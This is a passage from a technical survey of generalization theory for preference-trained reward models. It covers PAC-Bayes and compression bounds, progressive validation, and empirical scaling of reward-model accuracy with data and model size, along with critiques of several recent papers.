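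The defence is hardest to sustain for depth and weight size. Adding a layer never lowers the multi-layer bound, and with spectral norms of 1 it multiplies the bound by about 5. In one layer, the bound grows in proportion to the number of attention heads. A developer who followed these trends would choose the smallest and shallowest reward model that fits the training data. But Stiennon and colleagues' reward model with 6.7 billion parameters beat the one with 1.3 billion on news summaries. This doesn't contradict the theorems, because a larger network can have a larger gap and still a lower expected loss, but the theorems don't predict the improvement. Jiang and colleagues' image classifiers are more direct evidence, because the measure based on the product of spectral norms tended to be higher where the gap was smaller. The defence therefore holds for text length but fails for the product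 of norms, which is also what makes the bounds so large.

### Distance from the pretrained weights

Reward model training starts from a pretrained language model and may move the weights only slightly, but the bounds so far allow for any weights within the norm limits. Fine-tuning bounds replace the size of the weights, at least in part, with their distance from the pretrained weights.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Fine-tuning with Linear Teachers* (2021) shows how pretraining can reduce the data needed in a simple case, a network with one hidden layer whose weights barely move during training. The number of examples fine-tuning needs depends on the distance between the pretraining and target parameters, whereas training from random weights depends on the norm of the target parameters. If the bound is proportional to this distance divided by √n, where n is the number of examples, and the distance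 is a tenth of the target's norm, fine-tuning needs 100 times fewer examples for the same guarantee.

For deeper networks, *Distance-Based Regularisation of Deep Networks for Fine-Tuning* (2020) gives a bound that multiplies the product of the layer norms by a sum of the layers' distances from the pretrained weights. The bound does not depend directly on the number of weights. *Improved Regularization and Robustness for Fine-tuning in Neural Networks* (2021) derives a related bound and describes a tradeoff in which letting the weights move further increases what the network can learn but loosens the bound.

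The product of norms remains a problem in both, since it is about 4×10⁹ for 32 layers of norm 2. Ignoring constants, keeping the gap under 13 points with 100,000 pairs would require a summed distance below about 10⁻⁸, and a reward model whose weights moved so little would have learned almost nothing.

*Robust Fine-Tuning of Deep Neural Networks with Hessian-based Generalization Guarantees* (2022) combines the distance with the measured Hessian, which describes how sharply the loss curves around the trained weights. Its PAC-Bayes bound correlated closely with measured generalization error across seven fine-tuning methods. That is a small sample, and the correlation tests only how well the bound orders the methods, but it suggests that distance is more useful when combined with the network's measured sensitivity.

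These guarantees also require the pretrained weights to be independent of the fine-tuning data. Reward models can easily violate this condition. If the pretraining text included StackExchange pages, for example, the starting weights may already reflect the answers and votes that make up the preference pairs. The distance the weights moved during fine-tuning would then understate how much the model learned from those pairs.

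## PAC-Bayes and compression bounds

The fine-tuning bound that combined distance with the Hessian is a PAC-Bayes bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). PAC-Bayes bounds get looser the further training moves the network from a prior, which is a probability distribution over networks that the developer fixes before seeing the data. Because they don't depend on the richness of the whole model class, a network with billions of weights can have a useful bound if the training data changed it only a little.

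### Paying for distance from a prior

Call the prior P. After training, the developer chooses a second distribution Q, the posterior, which may depend on the data in any way. The theorem covers a randomized reward model that draws its weights from Q each time it compares two responses. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *VRM*, a paper about a new type of reward model, quote the version that McAllester published in 1999. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n independent pairs, every posterior Q satisfies

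expected error ≤ training error + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) + (5/2) ln n + 8) / (2n − 1) ).

The true and training errors in the bound are both averages over the posterior Q. With 100,000 preference pairs and δ = 0.05, the margin is 1.4 points if Q equals the prior P, and 7.2 points if the KL divergence between them is 1,000 nats. The bound still holds if the prior is badly chosen, but the divergence will be large.

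For fine-tuning, a natural prior is a Gaussian centred on the pretrained weights. If the posterior is a Gaussian centred on the fine-tuned weights and both have standard deviation s in every weight, then

KL(Q‖P) = (distance between the two centres)² / (2s²).

The divergence is half the squared distance that training moved the weights, measured in units of s, the standard deviation of the noise that the posterior adds to each weight. To keep the margin within 10 points at 100,000 pairs, the divergence must stay below about 1,960 nats, which limits the distance to 63s. Across 7 billion weights, the noise has a total length of about 84,000s, so the reward model would have to keep its accuracy under noise more than 1,300 times larger than the training update. It is easier to restrict the update to a few numbers and count the bits needed to write them down.

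### Counting bits

A compression bound is the special case of a PAC-Bayes bound in which the posterior puts all its probability on one network. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi et al., 2024) gives an elementary proof. Before training, the developer fixes a code that assigns each allowed weight update h a string of bits. An update with an ℓ-bit string gets prior probability P(h) = 2^(−ℓ). If no string is the beginning of another, these probabilities add up to at most 1.

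For any one update fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality says that the expected error exceeds the training error by more than t with probability at most e^(−2nt²). The team with 20 models split δ equally between them. Here each update gets a share of δ × P(h), so updates with short descriptions get more. Setting e^(−2nt²) equal to this share and solving for t gives

t = √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

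The shares add up to at most δ, so with probability 1 − δ the inequality holds for all updates at once, including the one that training selects. The string must also show where it ends, which adds about 2 log₂ C bits to a description of C bits. The result is

expected error ≤ training error + √( (C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

The formula has no term for the training procedure, so a developer can use any optimizer and any number of intermediate models. The complexity penalty depends only on the description length of the final update.

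The margin is close to what chance alone can produce. Suppose 2^1000 reward models, each identified by a 1,000-bit string, make random predictions on 100,000 training pairs. The model that fits the training labels best will match about 55.9% of them and 50% of new labels. Any bound that uses only training error and description length has to allow for this gap of almost 6 points.

### When a pretrained checkpoint can serve as the prior

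In a fine-tuning bound, the description covers only how the weights differ from the pretrained checkpoint, so the checkpoint itself adds nothing to the description length. This is valid because the proof fixes the prior P(h) before the data are drawn. If the checkpoint depends on the preference pairs, so does the prior, and Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies to each update separately.

If a developer trains a reward model until it has memorized all 100,000 labels and then uses that model as the reference checkpoint, the update from the checkpoint takes zero bits to describe. With zero training error and a margin of 0.4 points, the bound would certify 99.6% accuracy for a model that may do no better than chance on new pairs.

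Pretraining the checkpoint on other StackExchange pages does not violate independence, and it should make a short update more effective. But the pairs used in the bound must be fresh draws, which a developer can ensure by collecting them after the checkpoint's weights were fixed. If pretraining included the prompts and responses but no information about the votes, a weaker guarantee still holds. The bound then treats the pairs as fixed and only the labels as random, so it limits the error against new annotators on the same pairs.

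The description must also include choices made after looking at the data. A developer who tries 16 checkpoints and keeps the one with the best bound must add 4 bits to identify it, a negligible addition.

### Compressed language models

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues computed their bounds for language models that predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). They trained GPT-2 models from random weights on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages totaling 9 billion tokens. Starting from random weights avoids the independence problem because those weights contain no information about any text.

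The models had 124 to 849 million parameters, but training could adjust only a small vector of numbers. A fixed random matrix expanded this vector into low-rank changes to the attention layers and the final layer. The researchers rounded the numbers to 11 or 17 levels, then compressed them with a code that uses shorter strings for common values. The bound treats whole documents as the independent samples, since the tokens within a document depend on each other.

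For the model with 124 million parameters, the bound on the error rate was 96.4%, which is non-vacuous because random guessing has an error rate of 99.99%. But the network it covers performs poorly, with a validation loss of 10.5 bits per token, compared with 4.35 for the same architecture trained normally, and sample text made up of jumbled, ungrammatical fragments. The bound for the normally trained network was 70.8 bits per token, which is vacuous because random guessing scores 15.6.

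To cap the log-loss, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues mixed the model's predictions with a uniform distribution, which they gave a small weight α. The same method works for a reward model. If the model gives the preferred response probability p, the smoothed probability is (1 − α)p + α/2. The log-loss then has a range of ln(1 + 2(1 − α)/α), or 2.94 nats at α = 0.1.

Their appendix contains the result closest to reward modelling. They fine-tuned GPT-2 to decide whether two questions have the same meaning, using a dataset called QQP. The error bound was 35.3% starting from pretrained weights and 71.7% starting from random weights. They compare both with the 50% error of a coin toss, but about 63% of QQP pairs have different meanings, so always answering "different" gives an error of 37%. The better bound is only about 2 points lower. Preference pairs do not have this imbalance, because the order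 of the two responses is arbitrary.

Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, obtained bounds for models that people use in practice. They replaced Hoeffding's inequality with Azuma's, which allows each token to depend on the earlier ones, so the sample size became the number of tokens. With this sample size, the model's description can be long enough to include every weight. They evaluated published versions of Meta's LLaMA2 models, with about 2 bits per weight, on Amber, a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens.

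| Model | Compression | Data in the bound | Bound on next-token error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million weights | Small trained vector, from random weights | Documents of OpenWebText | 96.4% |
| GPT-2, 124 million weights | Rounding after normal training | 9 billion tokens | 74.8% |
| LLaMA2, 7 billion weights | 2 bits per weight | 1.2 trillion tokens | 47.5% |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion weights | 2 bits per weight | 1.2 trillion tokens | 58.3% |

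At 2 bits per weight, the margin in the error rate is about 6 percentage points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 20 for the 70-billion-parameter model. The larger model fits the data better but has a worse bound.

The quantized GPT-2 still wrote good text, so the guarantee applies to a competent model. However, it bounds only the average loss when the next token is redrawn for contexts already in the dataset. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues argue that this is still informative because many different words can follow most contexts. Across GPT-2 models of different sizes, an estimate of the bounded quantity had a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other tasks.

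Reward models can't count each token as a data point, because a preference pair has one label however many tokens it contains. Even with the 15 million pairs of *WorldPM*, describing 7 billion weights at 2 bits each gives a vacuous bound, with a margin of about 1,800 percentage points between training and expected accuracy.

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, computed compression bounds on the share of new problems that a fine-tuned language model with 4 billion parameters solves. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each answer, for example by running unit tests, so there is no reward model.

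They first trained a teacher with a conventional low-rank update, then trained a student from the same checkpoint to imitate the teacher's token probabilities. The student could adjust only 16 numbers at each of 249 places in the network, 3,984 in total. They then rounded these numbers to five levels and encoded them. The random matrices that expand the numbers into weight changes come from a seed fixed in advance, so they add no bits to the encoding. Trying ten numbers of levels added 4 bits.

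Bounds for fixed predictors do not allow for the randomness in a language model's answers. Zhu, Alur and Kang treat the random noise used to pick tokens as a separate input, so each answer is a fixed function of prompt, noise and weights. They drew 64 answers per prompt, which adds one eighth to the main margin. Evaluating only 4,096 of the training prompts adds another 2.2 points. A reward model always gives a response the same score, so its bound would need only the second addition, and only if the developer evaluated a sample of the pairs rather than all of them.

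| Task | Training prompts | Size of the update (bits) | Margin from the formula (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 |

These margins agree with the reported range of 6 to 11 points by which the guaranteed accuracy fell below the student's measured accuracy. The guarantees were also 9 to 51 points above the checkpoint's accuracy before fine-tuning. The largest gain was on database queries, where the checkpoint solved 4% of tasks and the student 64%. The task required a strict output format, so part of this gain may come from learning the format.

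The bound does not cover the teacher's update, which was on average 14,796 times larger than the student's. The students kept between 84% and 97% of the teachers' accuracy. With more conventional compression, even a rank-1 update to the 4-billion-parameter model gave a vacuous bound at every level of rounding. Training the small update directly, without a teacher, lowered the guarantee by 15 points on average.

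The independence condition may not hold. The problems came from public collections, including the MMLU benchmark, most of which predate the February 2026 release of the Qwen3.5 checkpoint. If its developers trained on some of these problems, the prior depends on the data. The paper's limitations cover changes of domain and larger models, but not this possibility.

A held-out set would also have given a stronger guarantee. Holding out 4,096 problems, less than 1% of each collection, would have given a test-set bound with a margin of 2.1 points that applied to the teacher as well.

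### A theorem for a variational reward model

Liu, Xu and colleagues state a PAC-Bayes theorem for VRM, a reward model trained on preferences. One part of the network takes the prompt and produces a distribution over weights for objectives such as safety or helpfulness. Another takes the prompt and response and produces a distribution over semantic features such as coherence. The model samples from both distributions, and a final network turns the samples into a reward.

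The theorem has the form of McAllester's bound, with the divergence replaced by a sum over the training set,

D = Σᵢ [ KL for the objective weights + KL for the features of each of the two responses ],

where each term compares the distribution that the network produces for pair i with a fixed prior. The posterior therefore covers the random values drawn for each pair. It does not cover the weights of the network that produces them, although training fits these weights to the same pairs. McAllester's theorem needs one distribution over predictors for the whole dataset, and the proof in the appendix moves from the divergence for one pair to the sum over all pairs without justifying the step.

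Even if the theorem is correct, it doesn't usefully bound accuracy. D is a sum with one term per pair, so it grows in proportion to n. If the average divergence per pair is k nats, the margin approaches √(k/2) rather than zero as the dataset grows. At k = 0.1, that limit is about 22 percentage points.

The bound also can't fall below 50%. If the model drew its values from the prior, the features of the two responses would have the same distribution, so it would order at least half of the pairs wrongly, counting ties as errors. By Pinsker's inequality, using the actual distribution instead of the prior lowers the error on a pair with divergence k by at most √(k/2). Averaged over the dataset, the training error is therefore at least ½ − √(D/(2n)). The margin is at least √(D/(2n)), so their sum is at least ½. More data or better training can't change this, so the bound is vacuous for every VRM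 model.

Liu, Xu and colleagues claim that the theorem gives VRM a tighter bound than a conventional reward model, arguing that a conventional model's divergence is fixed and can't be optimized. They do not calculate the divergence for either type or evaluate the bound numerically. VRM beat their conventional reward model in experiments, by 92.4% to 89.0%, but that result doesn't depend on the theorem.

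### A reward model with 100,000 pairs

The compression formula applies unchanged to a reward model, as long as the checkpoint is independent of the pairs. Suppose n = 100,000, δ = 0.05, and the compressed reward model orders 70% of its training pairs correctly.

| Size of the update | Margin (points) | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 1.0 | 69.0% |
| 100 bits | 2.0 | 68.0% |
| 1,000 bits | 6.0 | 64.0% |
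| 7,726 bits (the mathematics student) | 16.4 | 53.6% |
| 4 million bits (a million weights at 4 bits) | 372 | None |

The table holds training accuracy fixed, which makes the short updates look better than they should. A 1,000-bit description can encode about 430 numbers at five levels each, but 16 bits are unlikely to capture much of what annotators want. Even if no bits are needed to mark where the string ends, a margin of 1 point allows only 24 bits, enough to choose among 17 million updates.

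At 70% training accuracy, the guarantee stays above chance up to about 11,500 bits. The students that Zhu, Alur and Kang trained are within that limit, so a non-vacuous bound for a reward model looks achievable. Making it tight would take much more data. For a 1,000-bit update, the margin is 22.5 points with 7,000 pairs, the size of some human preference datasets, and reducing it to 1 point takes about 3.5 million pairs.

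Annotator disagreement makes the bound looser because even a perfect reward model has a high error rate against individual annotators. An error rate near zero fluctuates less than one near 50%, which Hoeffding's inequality doesn't account for. The sharper binomial version does. For the 1,000-bit update, it gives a margin of 5.6 points when the training error is 30%, but the margin would be only 1.7 points if the training error were 1%.

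Log-loss bounds are harder to make informative than accuracy bounds. Suppose a calibrated reward model gives the response it favors a probability of 75% on every pair. With α = 0.1, its smoothed log-loss is 0.56 nats and the 1,000-bit margin is 0.18. The total of 0.74 is worse than the 0.69 from always predicting 50%. With α = 0.5, the loss rises to 0.60 but the margin shrinks to 0.07, and the total of 0.66 is just below 0.69. The same model and update have an accuracy guarantee of 69%.

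None of these four papers reports a numerical PAC-Bayes or compression bound for a reward model trained on human preferences. The two papers on language models bound performance on next-token prediction and a few classification tasks. Zhu, Alur and Kang bound the accuracy of a policy, and Liu, Xu and colleagues prove a theorem but compute no numerical bound. A developer could adapt the teacher and student method by training a reward model in the usual way and then fitting a tiny update that reproduces its reward differences.

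### Scoring each pair before training on it

Reward models usually train in a single pass over the data, which allows a bound that does not depend on model capacity. Before each training step, the developer records how many pairs in the next batch the current model orders wrongly, then trains the model on that batch. This procedure, called progressive validation, counts mistakes only on pairs the model has not yet seen.

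The models at successive steps depend on the earlier data, so Hoeffding's inequality does not apply directly, but Azuma's does. With probability at least 1 − δ,

average expected error of the models along the way ≤ average recorded error + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

With 100,000 pairs the margin is 0.39 points, and with the 15 million pairs of *WorldPM* it would be 0.03. The formula doesn't depend on the number of weights, and every pair is also used for training, so the guarantee needs no extra labels.

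The guarantee covers the average model of the training run, but developers use the last one. Suppose that accuracy is 60% over the first 10,000 pairs and 70% over the remaining 90,000. The average is 69%, and the guarantee is 68.6%. If the developer decides in advance to count only the second half of the run, the margin between the average and the guarantee grows from 0.4 to 0.55 points, but the guarantee rises to 69.5%. The final model is probably at least as good as the average over the second half, but a harmful last update could make it worse. A strict guarantee requires picking one of the saved models at random for each comparison. For log-loss, averaging the models' predicted probabilities also works, because the loss of an average prediction is never higher than the average loss.

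Progressive validation fails on a second pass, because the model has already seen every label, and it requires a starting checkpoint that has not seen the pairs. If a dataset has several pairs for each prompt, the model may train on one before it scores another, and its recorded accuracy will then overstate its accuracy on new prompts. Keeping all the pairs from a prompt in the same batch avoids this, although the sample size in the formula should then be closer to the number of prompts than the number of pairs.

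### Certificate or explanation

The compression bound certifies the compressed reward model (the student), but a developer would have little reason to use the student if the larger model (the teacher) is more accurate. Unlabelled pairs can extend the guarantee to the teacher. When the two models order a pair the same way, they are both right or both wrong, so the teacher's error is at most the student's error plus the share of pairs on which they differ. Measuring that share requires no annotators. If the student is guaranteed 64% accuracy and the models differ on 8% of fresh pairs, the teacher's accuracy is at least 56%, minus a small sampling margin. The guarantee weakens as the teacher learns more that the student can't reproduce.

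The bound explains more than the test-set bound does. Memorizing the labels of 100,000 evenly matched pairs takes about 100,000 bits, so a 1,000-bit update that fits the training pairs well must encode a pattern that many of them share. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues found a similar effect when they rounded the weights of GPT-2 models more and more coarsely. The models' recall of random integer sequences declined much faster than their recall of sequences generated by simple rules. If reward models behave the same way, compression would remove memorized labels before it removed general preferences.

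This explanation takes the checkpoint as given and doesn't explain how pretraining made such short updates possible. On the question pairs, the same fine-tuning method gave a vacuous bound when it started from random weights, so most of what makes the task learnable was already in the pretrained network. This knowledge adds nothing to the complexity term of a fine-tuning bound. Including it would require describing all the weights, which made the bound vacuous by a factor of hundreds for a reward model with 100,000 pairs.

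The bound is also a poor guide to how large a reward model should be. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues report that bounds improve as models grow, and their four larger GPT-2 models all had lower loss bounds than the smallest. But the improvement was at most 0.17 bits per token and did not increase steadily with size. The error-rate bounds ranged from 96.0% to 96.7%, with no clear trend. They say it is unclear why larger models are more compressible.

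## How accuracy grows with data and model size, and what the theoretical rates say

In the best-known measurements, reward model accuracy rises by roughly the same amount each time the number of preference pairs doubles. Most theorems instead predict that the gain shrinks with each doubling.

### A logarithmic fit from 2022

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The training pairs came from conversations in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. Each model passed through the data once with a fixed learning rate, so its accuracy partway through training shows roughly what a smaller dataset would have achieved. Accuracy on the helpfulness data approximately followed

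accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000),

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of pairs.

The paper doesn't state the base of the logarithm in this formula, and the predicted gains differ by a factor of 2.3 between natural and base-10 logarithms. Two other calculations in the paper show that the logarithm is natural, since they give log(64) as about 4.2 and (log 10)/400 as about 1/174. On that reading, ten times more data adds 3.5 points of accuracy, and ten times more parameters add 1.6. Doubling the data adds 1.0 point, and doubling the parameters adds 0.5. With base-10 logarithms, the tenfold gains would be only 1.5 and 0.7 points. In either base, ten times more data adds as much accuracy as about 140 times more parameters.

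The fit covers a modest range of data. The helpfulness set contained about 96,000 comparisons, of which the standard split kept 5% for testing. At 80,000 pairs, the formula gives an accuracy of 65.7% for the smallest model and 71.5% for the largest.

It is unclear whether these models were close to the ceiling on accuracy. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons. This would put the ceiling at 76% or below if the two groups were one population, but they probably were not. The team also discarded every comparison in which the crowdworker expressed only the weakest preference, which should raise the ceiling.

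The formula did not hold on other data. On the summary comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues, models with a few hundred million parameters behaved quite differently from models with several billion. Bai and colleagues suggest that this may be because a model with 6 billion parameters had written the summaries. The trends were also less regular when they mixed comparisons about helpfulness with comparisons about harmful answers. On SafeRLHF, Shen and colleagues measured gains of 2.4 to 4.7% per doubling, at least twice the helpfulness figure. The slope of 0.015 therefore describes only the helpfulness dataset.

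### Fifteen million forum pairs

Wang and colleagues extended the range of data more than a hundredfold. They trained language models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on their 15 million StackExchange pairs and measured log-loss on 12 test sets from other sources.

Three of the test sets were adversarial, with rejected answers that contained planted errors, went off topic or left the task incomplete. Log-loss on these fell as a power law of the number of training pairs for all three model sizes. Six sets were objective, meaning that a test program or reference answer determined which response was correct. With more training pairs, the 1.5-billion-parameter model did not improve on any of these six. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on one set of programming problems and on instruction-following, but its loss rose on harder programming and science questions. The largest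 model improved on all six.

The remaining three sets contained subjective preferences from Chatbot Arena users, trained annotators (HelpSteer2) and GPT-4. Loss on these soon stopped falling and in some cases rose, whatever the model size. Wang and colleagues think the StackExchange models had learned to favor concise answers, which conflicts with some judges' tastes. When they adjusted for length and formatting, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion one, but more training data still did not help.

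Annotator disagreement can't fully explain these curves. It sets a minimum log-loss, which can make a curve flatten but not rise. A rising loss means that the model's predictions fit the test labels less well, either because the rewards are growing too large in scale or because StackExchange votes and the test labels reflect different preferences.

On held-out StackExchange pairs, accuracy increased with data and model size, but unevenly. When the longer answer was the chosen one, accuracy reached 82% very early in training and then stayed roughly level. When the shorter answer was chosen, accuracy started at 57% and rose logarithmically with the amount of data. Most of the slow improvement thus came from pairs that contradict a simple rule the model had learned at the start, that longer answers are better.

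This suggests one reason why accuracy curves can look logarithmic. Suppose some pairs follow patterns that take a thousand examples to learn, others ten thousand, others a hundred thousand and so on, with an equal share of pairs at each scale. Accuracy then rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in data, until the model has learned them all. Nobody has shown that preference data has this structure, but the split by length fits it.

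The training loss of the 72-billion-parameter model also fell logarithmically until about 12.6 million pairs, then dropped abruptly as the gradients spiked. Wang and colleagues interpret this as the discovery of a more general representation of preferences. The drop happened in one training run, so it is weak evidence of a general effect, but no smooth formula fitted to the first 12 million pairs would have predicted it.

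### Gains on human votes

Wang and colleagues also trained reward models on three existing preference datasets of very different sizes, with and without first training them on the StackExchange pairs. The table gives the models' accuracy on Chatbot Arena votes, adjusted for length and formatting.

| Dataset | Pairs | 7B | 7B, after forum pairs | 72B | 72B, after forum pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
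| HelpSteer2 | 7,000 | 63.3% | 64.9% | 64.8% | 66.7% |
| UltraFeedback | 100,000 | 63.2% | 63.9% | 65.1% | 66.9% |
| RLHFlow | 800,000 | 66.2% | 66.8% | 68.1% | 68.9% |

The 2022 formula predicts a gain of 1.6 points from 7 to 72 billion parameters. The measured gains are close to this, at 1.4, 1.9 and 2.0 points, after excluding the forum pairs and adjusting for style. The match depends partly on the style adjustment, because the gains range from 0.2 to 2.1 points without it.

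The formula overestimates the effect of data. It predicts that going from 7,000 to 800,000 pairs adds 7.1 points, but accuracy rose by 2.9 points for the smaller model and 3.4 for the larger (3.5 and 5.4 without the adjustment). Most of the gain came between 100,000 and 800,000 pairs, although the step from 7,000 to 100,000 was proportionally larger. Gains that grow like this fit neither a logarithmic curve, which gives equal gains for equal ratios, nor a curve that approaches a ceiling, where gains shrink. The three datasets also differ in prompts, responses and annotators, which probably matters as much as the number of pairs.

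### Better labels against more labels

Two other projects compared label quality with quantity more directly. In *CHEEMS*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) built a Chinese preference dataset with 37,618 pairs labelled by people and about 332,000 labelled by GPT-4o. They trained the same 72-billion-parameter language model on each part and tested it on human-labelled comparisons.

| Training data | Public prompts | Real user instructions |
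|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 85.2% | 82.3% |
| GPT-4o labels only | 77.8% | 74.3% |
| GPT-4o labels, balanced by length | 79.0% | 76.8% |
| GPT-4o labels, filtered by a reward model trained on human labels | 83.7% | 82.1% |
| Human labels plus the processed GPT-4o labels | 85.7% | 83.2% |

The human labels gave 7 to 8 points more accuracy with about a ninth of the data. GPT-4o's mistakes are partly systematic, so more pairs cannot fully make up for them, as they could for random label flips, which act like a reduction in n. Balancing the data so that longer answers did not win more often helped noticeably, and filtering with a model trained on human labels helped much more. A model trained on unlimited GPT-4o labels would learn GPT-4o's preferences exactly, including where they differ from human preferences.

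Adding all the processed GPT-4o pairs to the human ones made the dataset almost ten times larger but raised accuracy by only 0.5 and 0.9 points on the two test sets. These have 7,838 and 9,762 comparisons, so sampling error alone is about 0.8 points. The comparison also favors the human-labelled pairs, because they resemble the test set in who labelled them and how. Wen and colleagues do report that accuracy rose with the amount of data, and rose considerably as the language model grew from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

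Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, collected 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million. Annotators first checked a small set under a strict protocol, using search engines and code execution where needed. Language models then labelled more pairs with the checked examples in their prompts, focusing on the kinds of pair the current reward model got wrong. After eight rounds, the team had about a million pairs. They trained reward models on these and used them to screen tens of millions more without further human work.

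Skywork's reward model with 8 billion parameters reached 70.6% on the Chatbot Arena votes. Wang and colleagues' best model, with 72 billion parameters, reached 68.3% before the style adjustment. The two sets of scores are roughly comparable, because both groups also tested an older reward model, ArmoRM, and measured 60.2% and 60.6%. The smallest Skywork model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 65.3%, while an earlier open reward model with 70 billion parameters scored 64.2%. The 2022 formula predicts that the larger of these two models, which is 117 times the size of the smaller, should score 3.3 points higher.

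The 26 million pairs come from more than 40 sources, so some may closely resemble the Chatbot Arena data. That resemblance would raise this score, and so would curation. Based on their ablation experiments, Liu and colleagues report that scale and careful curation both contributed.

They also list scores for RM-R1, a family of 32-billion-parameter generative reward models that write out a judgment instead of returning a single number. The better RM-R1 model on RewardBench scored 92.9%, against 93.7% for the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model. On RM-Bench, which tests whether models detect small errors and resist the influence of style, the other RM-R1 model scored 83.9% against Skywork's 82.6%, but it trailed Skywork by more than 11 points on a third benchmark, RMB. How a model produces its judgment can thus matter as much as a large change in size, and none of the scaling formulas includes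 it.

Training on pairs with wider margins did not improve accuracy as consistently as margin conditions might suggest. Wang and colleagues grouped StackExchange pairs by the difference in votes between the two answers. Models trained on pairs that differed by one or two votes reached 63.1% on Chatbot Arena votes and 79.9% on RewardBench, while models trained on pairs that differed by 11 or more reached 62.5% and 85.2%. Vote difference is a poor measure of η, though, because all the answers on a popular page collect more votes.

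### What the theorems predict

The simplest theory covers a reward that is a weighted sum of d fixed features of the prompt and response, as when a developer trains only a linear layer on top of a frozen language model. The Bradley–Terry log-loss is then ordinary logistic regression on z, the difference between the two responses' feature vectors. Let θ be the true weights and H = E[σ′(θ·z) zzᵀ] the curvature of the expected log-loss at θ. For large n, the estimated weights θ̂ scatter around θ with covariance H⁻¹/n. The excess log-loss is about ½(θ̂ − θ)ᵀH(θ̂ − θ), which averages ½ × trace(HH⁻¹)/n, so

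expected excess log-loss ≈ d / (2n).

This requires independent pairs, a true reward exactly linear in the features, and many more pairs than features. With 4,096 features and 100,000 pairs, the excess is 0.02 nats.

In the worst case, an excess log-loss of 0.02 nats could lower accuracy by 20 points, but the typical drop is much smaller. Near an even split, the KL divergence is about 2(p − η)², so 0.02 nats corresponds to a mean squared error of 0.01 in the predicted probability. If η is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the errors are equally likely to be positive or negative, the accuracy lost on near ties equals this mean squared error, or about 1 point.

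With 4,096 features and n pairs, the accuracy lost is then about 1,000/n. Doubling the data from 100,000 to 200,000 pairs would raise accuracy by half a point, and the next doubling by a quarter of a point. The 2022 formula gives a gain of one point for every doubling, so this theory predicts the wrong trend for those data.

The nonparametric rates for smooth η are slower. In the earlier example with 10 input dimensions, excess ranking error falls as n^(−1/7) without a margin condition and as n^(−2/7) when the density of η near one half is bounded. Doubling the data removes 9% of the excess error in the first case and 18% in the second, compared with 50% for the linear model. At the n^(−1/7) rate, a model 11 points below its ceiling would gain about one point per doubling, which matches the measurements.

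This agreement depends entirely on the choice of 10 dimensions. Language models represent text with thousands of numbers, and under the same formula with 4,096 dimensions, a doubling removes 0.03% of the gap. The theory can match almost any slow curve if the dimension is chosen after seeing the results.

Im and Li (2024), in *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*, analyse training on a mixture of different values or personality traits. Their theorem covers direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The trained model defines an implicit reward for each response, proportional to how much training raised the response's log-probability. A pair counts as correct if the preferred response has the higher reward.

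The theorem assumes K concepts, such as risk aversion. For each concept, the model's internal representations form two Gaussian clusters, one for statements that express the concept and one for statements that oppose it. Responses are a single token long, training changes only the last layer, and all statements in a cluster have the same preferred response. With Q samples from each cluster, the error is at most

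2K Q² e^(−Q^(1/4)/6)

with high probability when Q is large. The error falls faster than any power of Q in the limit, but the limit is very far away. With one concept, the bound drops below 50% only when Q exceeds about 6 billion, which means 12 billion preference pairs. With 100 concepts it takes about 1.9 trillion pairs. The Q² factor also makes the bound rise with more data until Q reaches 5.3 million. (The paper's appendix has a tighter version.)

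The theorem also requires each cluster's width to be at most 1/(4√Q), so the clusters must become narrower as the dataset grows. It therefore doesn't describe what happens when a developer collects more pairs from a fixed source. At 6 billion samples, a statement would have to lie more than 300,000 standard deviations from the centre of its cluster to reach the midpoint between the two clusters. An ordinary classifier would almost never make a mistake on such data, but the bound still allows an error of 50%.

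The theorem assumes noise-free labels, so its error tends to zero and it has no equivalent of annotator disagreement. It also assumes that the component shared by all representations is at most half as long as a concept vector, which implies a cosine similarity of at most 0.2 between statements about different concepts. Im and Li measured representations of personality statements in Llama-2, a 7-billion-parameter language model, and found a high average similarity. This is evidence for a shared component, as they say, but the component appears to be larger than the theorem allows. Their test data also has the same two responses, yes and no, for every trait, which the theorem does not allow.

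When they fine-tuned Llama-2 on statements about 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 traits, the reward margin on new statements grew more slowly with more traits. This supports one qualitative prediction of the theorem. A developer whose preference data covers many distinct values should therefore expect to need more training, although the theorem can't be used to calculate how much.

| Theory | Main assumptions | Predicted error | Effect of doubling the data |
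|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley–Terry | True reward linear in d known features | Excess log-loss d/(2n) | Halves the remaining gap |
| Nonparametric, 10 dimensions | Smooth η, no pretraining | n^(−1/7) to n^(−2/7) | Removes 9 to 18% of the gap |
| Im and Li | Separate, ever narrower clusters, no label noise | 2KQ² e^(−Q^(1/4)/6) | Raises the bound at first, then lowers it rapidly |
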